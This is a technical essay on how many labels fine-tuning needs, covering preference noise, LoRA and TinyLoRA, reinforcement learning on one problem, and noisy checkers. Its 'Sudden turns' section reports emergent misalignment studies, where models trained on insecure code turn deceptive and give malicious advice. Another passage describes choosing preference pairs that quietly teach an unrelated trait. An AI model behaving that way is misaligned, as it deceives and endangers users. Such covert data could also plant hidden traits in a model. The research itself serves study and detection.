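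P(rater prefers y₁) = Ψ(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₀)),

where Ψ is an unknown increasing link function. The prompt and the two answers affect the label only through one number, which Kallus calls the index. DPO uses the same log-ratios but assumes that Ψ is the logistic function.

Not knowing the link makes the search only a little harder. Rajaraman and Han point out that every non-constant increasing link has an information exponent of 1. Ψ(z) tends to be larger when z is positive than when it is negative, so the average of Ψ(z)·z is positive. Random flips at a rate below one half leave the link increasing, so the exponent stays at 1.

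A bias that all raters share also fits the model, because it adds a term to the reward, so a good fit is no evidence that the raters are right.

Assuming the wrong link can still hurt the trained model. Kallus fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts. When the labels followed the logistic function, DPO did about as well as methods that don't assume a particular link, but it fell behind as the true link moved away from the logistic. With only four runs per setting, this evidence is suggestive at best.

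The reduction also requires the same link function for every pair, but real raters are less consistent on some prompts than on others. If we can assume only that the better answer is more likely to win, we can learn from the labels which answer is better but not by how much. For a linear index, the error of a classic estimator then falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes eight times as many labels instead of four.

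### From one number to one direction

Kallus's index can be any function that a network can compute, but the SGD theorems assume it is a projection onto a fixed vector. Some measurements suggest that this assumption is approximately right. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large matrices from the scores that language models give to possible continuations of many texts. Low-rank matrices approximated them well, so a continuation's log-probability is roughly the inner product of one vector for the text and another for the continuation.

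Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes, apply this to fine-tuning. Each prompt and answer together have a vector ψ(x, y), which fine-tuning hardly changes. What moves is a single vector φ that represents the model's default behaviour. Then

h(x, y) ≈ (φ* − φ₀)·ψ(x, y),

where φ₀ belongs to the base model and φ* to the best one. Putting this into Kallus's index gives the familiar single-index model. The target direction v is the direction of φ* − φ₀, and the input is the difference ψ(x, y₁) − ψ(x, y₀).

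This bridge combines a theorem with a hypothesis, so it is weaker than a theorem. Syla and Li treat a fixed ψ as a working assumption. Kallus's proofs also concern methods that find the best fit to the data, however long that takes, so they don't limit how long SGD spends on a plateau. In the easy case, where the index is linear, Kallus's bound and the SGD theorems for k = 1 both imply a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of directions.

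### What each symbol stands for

| Symbol | Meaning in fine-tuning | A possible measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| d or s | Directions that the update can use and in which the answers differ | Rank of the matrix of answer differences |
| m0 | How well the base model already represents the wanted distinction | How often a direction taken from the base model ranks clean pairs correctly |
| p | Annotator errors unrelated to the answers | Asking raters to label the same pairs twice |
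| Angle between v and the raters' direction | Bias that the raters share | Comparison with trusted labels from outside the group |

None of these measurements is precise. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) suggests a dimension of around 10,000, but there is no sharp cutoff. In OLMo-7B, an open model, Golowich and colleagues found that the singular values, which give the strength of successive directions, fall roughly as i^(−0.54). At that rate, the first 500 of 10,000 directions account for about three quarters of the total squared strength. Whether s is 500 or 10,000 therefore depends on how much accuracy the developer wants.

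A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network's internal activations, could help estimate the starting overlap m0. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such a probe can predict whether a model's coming answer will be correct, and the same tool could test other distinctions. In the Gaussian model, a direction ranks 67% of clean pairs correctly if m0 is 0.5 and 51.6% if m0 is 0.05. Distinguishing 51.6% from chance takes about 4,000 clean pairs. A probe can overstate m0 because it can find information that the trainable weights don't start from, as with LoRA.

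Estimating p from how often repeated labels disagree gives too high a value, because raters also change their minds when two answers are about equally good. At p = 0.3, label noise alone makes two labels for the same pair disagree 42% of the time.

### A worked label budget

These estimates assume that s = 500, p = 0.3, and training stays within those 500 directions. They leave out constants and logarithms. The random errors multiply every example count by 6.25. For k = 3, the warm-start formula adds a factor of 1/m0².

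| Case | Calculation | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1, any m0 | 500 × 6.25 | 3,125 |
| k = 3, m0 = 0.5 | 500 × 4 × 6.25 | 12,500 |
| k = 3, m0 = 0.05 | 500 × 400 × 6.25 | 1,250,000 |

An overlap of 0.05 is hardly better than chance, since a random starting direction in 500 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.045. The last row therefore shows how many examples it takes to teach a hard distinction that the base model lacks.

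Starting from the middle row, raising p to 0.4 multiplies the count by 4, raising s to 10,000 multiplies it by 20, and lowering m0 to 0.05 multiplies it by 100. The starting overlap m0 matters most, but only if k is 3 or more. At k = 1, the count doesn't depend on it. If the wanted quality is close to linear in features that the base model already has, Kallus's reduction puts preference labels in the top row. The other two rows apply only if the quality depends on those features nonlinearly, with the first two Hermite terms missing.

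The totals are not very reliable because they leave out a constant. If that constant were 0.1 or 100, the top row would become about 300 or 300,000. Two runs with the same model, prompts and training method share most of the constant, so ratios such as 6.25 are more reliable. The ratio of 100 is less reliable than those because the formula behind it is partly heuristic. The table also leaves out systematic errors, which would limit the student's accuracy in every row.

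### Five predictions

1. **The number of labels follows the effective dimension, not the parameter count.** If each of seven billion parameters counted as a direction, the top row would rise to 44 billion labels. A larger model should need about as many labels as a smaller one for the same task, or fewer if its pretraining has ruled out more directions. The prediction fails if the number of labels grows in proportion to model size.

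2. **Random errors multiply the number of labels by about 1/(1 − 2p)².** A developer can test this without knowing how noisy the labels already are. Flipping a further fraction q at random multiplies the remaining signal by 1 − 2q, whatever the original error rate was. With q = 0.3, it should take about 6.25 times as many labels to get back to the same accuracy, provided the developer retunes the learning rate. A loss of accuracy that no number of extra labels could repair would count against the prediction.

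3. **Systematic errors set a floor that more labels do not lower.** Accuracy on trusted labels should level off at a point that depends on the bias and not on the size of the dataset. The bridge also explains how a faint bias can matter. Suppose every example has a vector of length 1, with a component of 0.01 along a shared bias and an otherwise random direction. The sum of 100 such vectors has an overlap of 0.1 with the bias, and the sum of 10,000 has an overlap of 0.71. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this effect to pick ordinary preference pairs that would teach an unrelated trait, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on pairs chosen this way strengthens the trait more than DPO on random pairs.

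4. **A plateau appears only when the base model lacks the distinction.** A long plateau on a task where the base model already ranks two thirds of clean pairs correctly would be evidence against this. A missing plateau proves little, because at k = 1 there is none from any start. LoRA complicates the test, since strong pretraining can slow its first steps, but in that case the error is already low when training begins.

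5. **More weak labels can eventually hurt.** This should happen when the student starts out knowing something that its supervisor does not and is also able to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy on trusted labels should then rise, peak and fall, while agreement with the supervisor keeps rising. A student that starts with no knowledge should only level off. If a student copied more and more of its supervisor's mistakes and its accuracy never fell, the explanation would be wrong.

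The floor in the third prediction can also appear with perfect raters, if the network cannot represent the best model π*. Kallus notes that the preference labels still follow a single-index model in that case, but each training method approaches its own best approximation, which may produce a poor policy. A developer who sees accuracy level off therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the raters are the cause.

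### Objections to the bridge

Text is discrete, and the features a network computes from it are not Gaussian. But SGD depends on the input only through projections such as w·x. A projection sums many coordinates, so it can be close to Gaussian even when no single coordinate is. Gheissari and Jagannath's result for non-Gaussian inputs relies on this fact. It also covers some classification tasks with the cross-entropy loss, which reward models use. The result requires that no coordinate carry much of the weight, and a feature such as answer length could easily break this condition. Because the result covers only the descent, the objection that real inputs are not Gaussian is strongest against the fourth prediction.

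A second objection is that raters care about many things at once. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examined a reward model trained on 400,000 preferences and found that different answers' scores seemed to depend on different qualities, and sometimes on none of those the researchers had defined in advance. But if a rater adds up helpfulness, accuracy and tone with fixed weights, the total is still one projection. The problem arises when the weights change with the prompt, or when groups of raters want different things.

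In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network learning the kind of target that Ren and Lee used, with r perpendicular directions. As in Ren and Lee's analysis, the network first finds the subspace and later separates the directions. Up to logarithmic factors, the time to finish the first stage doesn't depend on r, while the time to finish the second is proportional to r, so with 20 directions the separation takes roughly 20 times as long. The directions also compete, because once the network has fitted the average label, which it does first, the total size of its weights is nearly fixed and one part can grow only if another shrinks. For fine-tuning, this would mean that a model can learn the general area of what raters want well before it can tell their separate wishes apart.

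Adaptive optimizers are a smaller problem. Developers mostly train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, and the choice of optimizer affects speed. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that a simplified Adam can need a number of steps at least proportional to the condition number, the ratio between the strongest and weakest directions to be learned, while a newer optimizer, Muon, avoids this. In a single pass at a fixed batch size, more steps require more labels. But an optimizer cannot lower the exponent by transforming yes-or-no labels, and the bound for randomly flipped preferences holds for every estimator. Comparing runs that use the same optimizer should remove much of the remaining difference.

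Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs is the most serious objection, because the model then chooses its own training data. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analysed a model with fixed features that generates an answer and learns from a reward of 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of reward checks needed to bring the error down to ε is roughly proportional to

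1/α + 1/ε.

For ε = 0.01, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 means training needs ten times the resources. If the base model can only guess, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. For an answer made of twenty choices between two words, α is about one in a million. Rewarding each correct step instead of the finished answer keeps the resources needed from growing exponentially with length. The probability α therefore plays a role like that of m0, but a model can represent a distinction well and still almost never write the right answer.

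Training can also undo a good start. In an example from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), the base model gives the best answer a probability of 1/6 and a second answer 1/3, and divides the rest among worthless ones. Even with exact gradients, the best answer has to become exponentially less likely before the model can become nearly optimal. Rajaraman and Han found a similar problem for learners that choose inputs close to their current estimate. If the reward first falls and then rises along the target direction, a learner that starts with an overlap of at most 0.1 is very unlikely to get past 0.2.

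Given these results, the predictions apply only to training on a fixed set of labels, which includes DPO and the training of reward models. Reinforcement learning against the reward model adds no labels, but the number of labels used to train an accurate reward model does not determine how well the final model will behave.

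## Experiments on the number of examples

Testing two of the five predictions, those about effective dimension and plateaus, requires only clean labels. Few experiments test either directly. Most fine-tune open models on worked solutions or problems with checkable answers rather than on preference labels, and most report accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy.

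### How small an update can be

Fine-tuning researchers already had their own measure of dimension, called a task's intrinsic dimension. To find it, they fix a few random directions in the space of all the weights, train only the distances moved along them, and add directions until the model reaches a set share of its usual accuracy. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions needed. Chunyuan Li and colleagues measured it for neural networks in 2018, and in 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta used it to explain why fine-tuning a language model works so well.

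LoRA doesn't reach such small numbers. Even at rank 1, it trains about three million parameters in Llama3-8B. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that rank 1 can match full fine-tuning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It changes a frozen weight matrix by

UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

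Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest components of the matrix, the P's are fixed random 2-by-2 matrices, and training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
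| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The starting score may be too low, because the paper lists 88.2% for the same untrained model in a second experiment, which used harder training problems. Training 13 parameters raises that only to 91.8%. The average over six benchmarks in that experiment is better evidence. It rises from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 parameters are trained, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

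Larger models also need smaller updates. In the same experiment, training 13 parameters gave the 7B model 66% of the improvement from full training, while training 16 gave a 3B model only 29%. This supports the prediction about dimension, because the number of directions that matter doesn't grow with the parameter count. But it provides little evidence about the number of labels needed. The GSM8K runs used 90,000 graded answers, from three passes with four attempts per problem, and Morris and colleagues did not test whether small updates would work with fewer.

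The result also fits poorly with the idea of a single hidden direction, at least in weight space. If only one direction in the 7.6-billion-dimensional space worked, a random 13-dimensional subspace would overlap with it by only about √(13/7.6 billion), or 0.00004. TinyLoRA's directions are not fully random, because it builds them from each matrix's strongest components. Still, its success suggests that many different updates produce similar behaviour, which would make the search easier than the theorems assume.

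Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, which supervised training has to fit along with the useful ones. In reinforcement learning, all the useful information is in the reward, which is at most one bit per graded answer. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

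Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured adaptation as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it can use the pretrained model's weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they looked for short programs containing compressed training examples, a small adapter or a prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

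A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so about 4,400 perfect labels could hold as much information as that program. The easiest case in the label budget above, at 3,125 labels, is of the same order of magnitude. This is probably a coincidence, because SGD usually extracts much less than one bit from each label.

High scores can require much longer programs. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the programs reached about 50 billion bits. Models that their developers had already fine-tuned improved little beyond 10,000 bits. That fine-tuning had included the GSM8K training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

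### What a thousand examples can teach

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, and got a strong chat assistant. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that accuracy keeps improving after the first few examples. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors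 kept falling as the data grew.

They then compared LIMA with the same number of examples from the task itself, using Llama-3 8B:

| Training data | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on multi-step questions | GSM8K answers preferred by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 21% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 examples of the task | 46.5% | 36% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model's mathematics answers, even though about 85% of them were wrong. The original case for LIMA relied on similar comparisons between answers, which may have measured style more than ability.

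The two studies are compatible if style and skill are different targets. A base model can already write in many styles, and a hundred examples are enough to select one. Getting better at mathematics probably involves many directions, some much weaker than others, and performance would rise gradually as the model learned them one after another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the related point that how superficial an adaptation looks depends on the score required.

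In the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, larger models gained more than smaller ones from additional examples. This supports the prediction that the number of labels needed doesn't grow with model size, although there were few runs with 70-billion-parameter models. The prediction about plateaus remains untested, because five dataset sizes between 100 and 10,000 are too few to reveal a short plateau.

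These counts also don't translate directly into counts of preference labels. In a summary of more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, Raghavendra writes that preference data give a weaker signal per example than worked solutions.

### Reinforcement learning from one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single mathematics problem. Training on that problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, which matched the result of training on 1,209 problems. Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked about as well. The untrained model could usually solve all of it except the final cube root.

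A single problem supplied many labels, however, because the model made 1,024 attempts at it in every step and each attempt received a grade. The best run with the sail problem lasted 1,860 steps, which comes to about 1.9 million grades. Most of the later grades carried little information, because the model had already begun to solve the problem almost every time before step 100. Its average score on six benchmarks still rose by 3.4 percentage points between steps 100 and 1,540. This differs from the plateau in the theory, where accuracy on new inputs also stays flat.

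Much of the improvement did not require grades. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the model still scored 63.4% on MATH500, achieving about 70% of the complete method's improvement.

Several later studies concluded that much of the gain came from learning to present answers properly:

- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain only brings the model back to its score without the template. The paper also argues that Qwen had memorized some of the test problems.
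- *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded only the format and length of answers, never their correctness, and came close to the usual results. The gains also appeared on tests published after the models, so memorization cannot explain all of them.
- *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy rose far more when only answers in the trained format counted. In another study it describes, part of the gain remained after the researchers controlled the prompt format.

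Wang and colleagues agree that fixing the format accounts for a large part of the gain, whether with one problem or 1,209, but they found a clear further gain from the sail problem.

Other models benefit less. Training on one problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models from the OLMo2 and Llama3 families. The choice of problem also matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem works better than existing ones.

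These experiments support the theory's general claim that a good starting point reduces the supervision needed. They also fit Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result that reinforcement learning depends on how often the base model already succeeds. Training on a problem that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B almost never solved raised the model's MATH500 score by only 9 points, while training on most other problems raised it by about 30. But the experiments do not test the prediction about dimension, because they did not vary the effective dimension or the number of grades in a controlled way.

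### Sudden turns during fine-tuning

The best candidates for a search phase in language models come from research on emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines this as broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. Models they trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, while models trained on secure code did not.

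Emergent misalignment needs only a small update. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied it with rank-1 adapters on just nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In another 2025 study, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that the direction learned by a rank-1 adapter turned suddenly as the model became misaligned. The end of a search phase might look like this, with a flat stretch followed by a sudden turn.

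Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a rank-1 adapter for the same model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. At each step, they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five, on a scale where −1 is a straight line and +1 is a complete reversal. The value jumped near step 200, after roughly 1,600 examples, but the jump did not coincide with a change in misaligned behaviour. It also did not recur when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again.

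This replication is not decisive, because the turn occurred in runs with the rank-1 adapter, while Rao and colleagues compare it with behaviour scores from runs with a larger, rank-32 adapter. But misalignment also rose soon after training on bad advice began in the rank-1 runs, so there was no long plateau in behaviour.

Even if the turn is real, it doesn't look much like the end of a search phase. While noise dominates, successive movements are almost unrelated, so the value should be near 0. Once w heads for the target, the value should fall towards −1 and stay there. A brief jump upwards suggests a sharp turn on an otherwise steadier path. Optimizers with momentum would blur this difference, so the comparison is only suggestive.

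The model's starting overlap with the target direction also seems to be well above 1/√d. *Follow the Gradient* cites evidence that different narrow datasets push models towards the same internal representation of misalignment, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) isolates such a representation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

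There are two simpler explanations for a delay followed by a jump. First, LoRA's near-zero start can delay learning even when the target is easy to find. Second, Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100, and such a cutoff can make a gradual decline in alignment look sudden. Starting the adapter at several sizes would help separate the explanations, because a delay caused by the near-zero start should shrink when the start is larger. Without such a test, these experiments neither support nor contradict the prediction about plateaus.

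The same study gives a reason to distrust very small label counts. Misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then to resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent recovery largely disappeared, and the models could become misaligned again.

### When a better start does not help

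A model that starts ahead because of earlier fine-tuning can stay ahead without learning much more from new examples. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3 8B about 100 news events that happened after its pretraining data ended. They trained both the base model and a version already fine-tuned for multi-step reasoning, then asked questions that required combining an event with other knowledge. The base model improved from 12% to 37% and the fine-tuned one from 27% to 55%. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead, but it gained 28 points, barely more than the base model's 25.

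More pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B on HH-RLHF. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of words) then scored up to 3 points lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2 points lower on science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained version had been better. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

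The versions of OLMo-1B came from a single pretraining run whose learning rate was changing, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore also pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, letting the learning rate fall to zero in each run. Random changes of a fixed size and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate both did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the damage on some tasks but not others.

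They explain the effect with a two-layer linear network that learns features in order of strength, σ₁ > σ₂ > …. If random noise of variance γ² then hits every weight, learning the n-th feature changes the expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ)σₙ,

where d is the width of the network. A new feature improves the model but also gives the noise another place to do harm. Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², the harm is larger, and further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

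This theory is about forgetting, not the time needed to find a new direction. The experiments did not measure how many labels each version needed, so they are not evidence for or against either prediction. They do show that the starting overlap does not fully describe a starting point, because two models with the same overlap can differ in how easily fine-tuning damages them.

Nwemadji and colleagues used image experiments to test the slowdown predicted by their LoRA theory. They pretrained a small vision transformer on one dataset, froze it at several points in training, and then trained LoRA adapters on another dataset, along with a new output layer where the classes differed. They tested two transfers, one from handwritten letters to pictures of clothing and one from photographs of objects to house numbers.

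| Transfer | Pretraining checkpoint | Accuracy on the first dataset | New task, 20 epochs | New task, 100 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters to clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| Letters to clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| Letters to clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% |
| Objects to house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 27.4% | 40.3% |
| Objects to house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 26.5% | 37.5% |
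| Objects to house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 23.9% | 35.6% |

The most heavily pretrained model did worst on the new task in both cases, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the table gives accuracy at only two fixed times, so it doesn't measure how long a plateau lasts. If heavy pretraining only delayed learning, its disadvantage should shrink as training continues. For clothing, the gap between checkpoints 5 and 100 stayed at about 2.7 points from epoch 20 to epoch 100, although accuracy had nearly stopped rising. Heavy pretraining therefore seems to have lowered the accuracy the model could reach, rather than just slowing its learning. For house numbers, the gap between the first and last checkpoints grew from 3.4 to 4.7 points, but accuracy was still rising quickly, so a long delay remains possible.

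## Experiments on wrong labels

The other three predictions are about wrong labels. Flipping each label at random with probability p multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2p)², systematic errors leave some error that more labels can't remove, and adding too many weak labels can eventually make the result worse. Most experiments fix the number of labels and measure how accuracy falls as the labels get worse, so they test the prediction about random flips only indirectly.

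### Flipped preference labels

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped the labels on 10, 20 or 30% of 19,852 comparisons from the preference dataset UltraFeedback and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on the result. A separate reward model compared its answers with those of the same model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

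| Labels flipped | Clean labels with the same information, in theory | DPO | Robust DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 19,900 | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 12,700 | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 7,100 | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 3,200 | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The DPO results fit the prediction well. The win rate falls by about 6 points each time the theoretical number of clean labels halves, as we would expect if it grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. But there are only three data points. A run on 3,200 clean comparisons would test this properly, as would a run on 6.25 times as many labels with 30% flipped.

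Reliability-weighted DPO gives a comparison less weight when the model confidently predicts the opposite label. Its win rate in the last column did not fall at all, which seems to contradict the theorem that no method can avoid the harm from random flips. But much of the gain probably has nothing to do with finding the wrong labels. The method already beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, and another method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average although it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels. Both methods also became slightly worse at predicting clean preferences.

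Reliability weighting flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, and at best half of the labels it flagged were wrong. The flags became more accurate in the second epoch, which fits the theory that wrong labels stand out only after the network has found the signal.

Simulations with a linear reward give a cleaner test because the target direction is known. Luo and colleagues found that the learned direction was on average 8.6 degrees from the target with corrected labels and 22 degrees with 10 to 40% of them flipped, which is 2.55 times as far. In theory, the error grows with the flip rate p as 1/(1 − 2p), which averages 2.6 over the four rates they used. Robust DPO ended at the same angle as DPO and improved only the length of the learned vector, which also matches the theory.

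### Checkers that make random mistakes

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, an automatic checker grades each answer. It can accept wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Let J be 1 minus the sum of these two error rates. If both rates equal p, then J = 1 − 2p.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, studied Dr. GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. They proved that random checker errors multiply its average gradient by J, so 1/J² is the natural counterpart of 1/(1 − 2p)². They then trained two small models on GSM8K:

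| False positives, false negatives | J | 1/J² | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 2 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 4 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 11 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
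| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 100 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

For Qwen, each doubling of 1/J² lowers accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points, so accuracy again falls roughly with the logarithm of the predicted factor. The Llama results are less regular.

The corrected columns suggest that noise does more than destroy information. The correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by J. The constant cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so the correction only multiplies the rewards by 1/J. This rescaling adds no information, yet at J = 0.3 it recovers half of what Qwen lost, and under light noise it raises Llama's score above the one it reached with a perfect checker.

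Some of the damage must therefore come from rewards that are too small relative to other training settings, such as the penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that when this penalty is fixed, GRPO settles at a lower accuracy with noisy rewards, however long it runs. So random errors can also leave a lasting loss of accuracy, but this loss is due to the penalty, which a developer can weaken.

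Noise also affects some models much more than others. On the harder MATH benchmark, lowering J to 0.3 reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 52.2% to 24.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B stayed within two points of its clean score. A factor that depends only on J cannot explain that difference.

Without a penalty, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that noise changes only the speed of learning as long as J is positive. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random:

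| J | False positives, false negatives | Problems solved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | None | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20%, 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70%, 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50%, 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60%, 50% | 0.2% |

The gain is roughly proportional to J. At J = 0.7, the model gained 73% as much as it did with a perfect checker, and at J = 0.3 it gained 40% or 23% as much, depending on the type of error. These results are compatible with a factor of J², although the effect looks milder. At a fixed learning rate, noise multiplies the progress of each step by J. The second factor of J appears only when gradient noise requires smaller steps, and averaging over many answers may have made them unnecessary here. A learning curve that flattens with more data would also hide part of the effect of the noise.

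Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The untrained model solved only 13% of the problems, so a checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives more than 80% of its rewards to wrong answers at the start of training. As the last row shows, training goes wrong quickly once J is even slightly negative. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, which was too early to tell whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

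### Why some noisy rewards seem harmless

Other experiments found much greater tolerance of wrong labels. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions. In theory, flipping 40% of labels multiplies the number needed by 25.

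A second experiment by Lv and colleagues explains much of this. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First, I need to". It still reached 70.2%, although its score later declined. Rewarding correct answers therefore added only 5.6 points to the peak score, and 40% noise removed about two thirds of that gain. The overall loss was small mostly because the model needed little information from the rewards about which answers were right.

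Similar results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B attracted much attention in 2025. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, correct rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 24.6 points, random rewards by 15.8, and rewards given only for incorrect answers by 21.2.

The last figure is misleading. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly incorrect answer keys with GPT-5 Pro, automatic tests and manual review, and found that at least 16% of them were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the original software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After they removed these problems, a model trained on wrong keys scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and no higher than one rewarded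 for putting its answer in a box.

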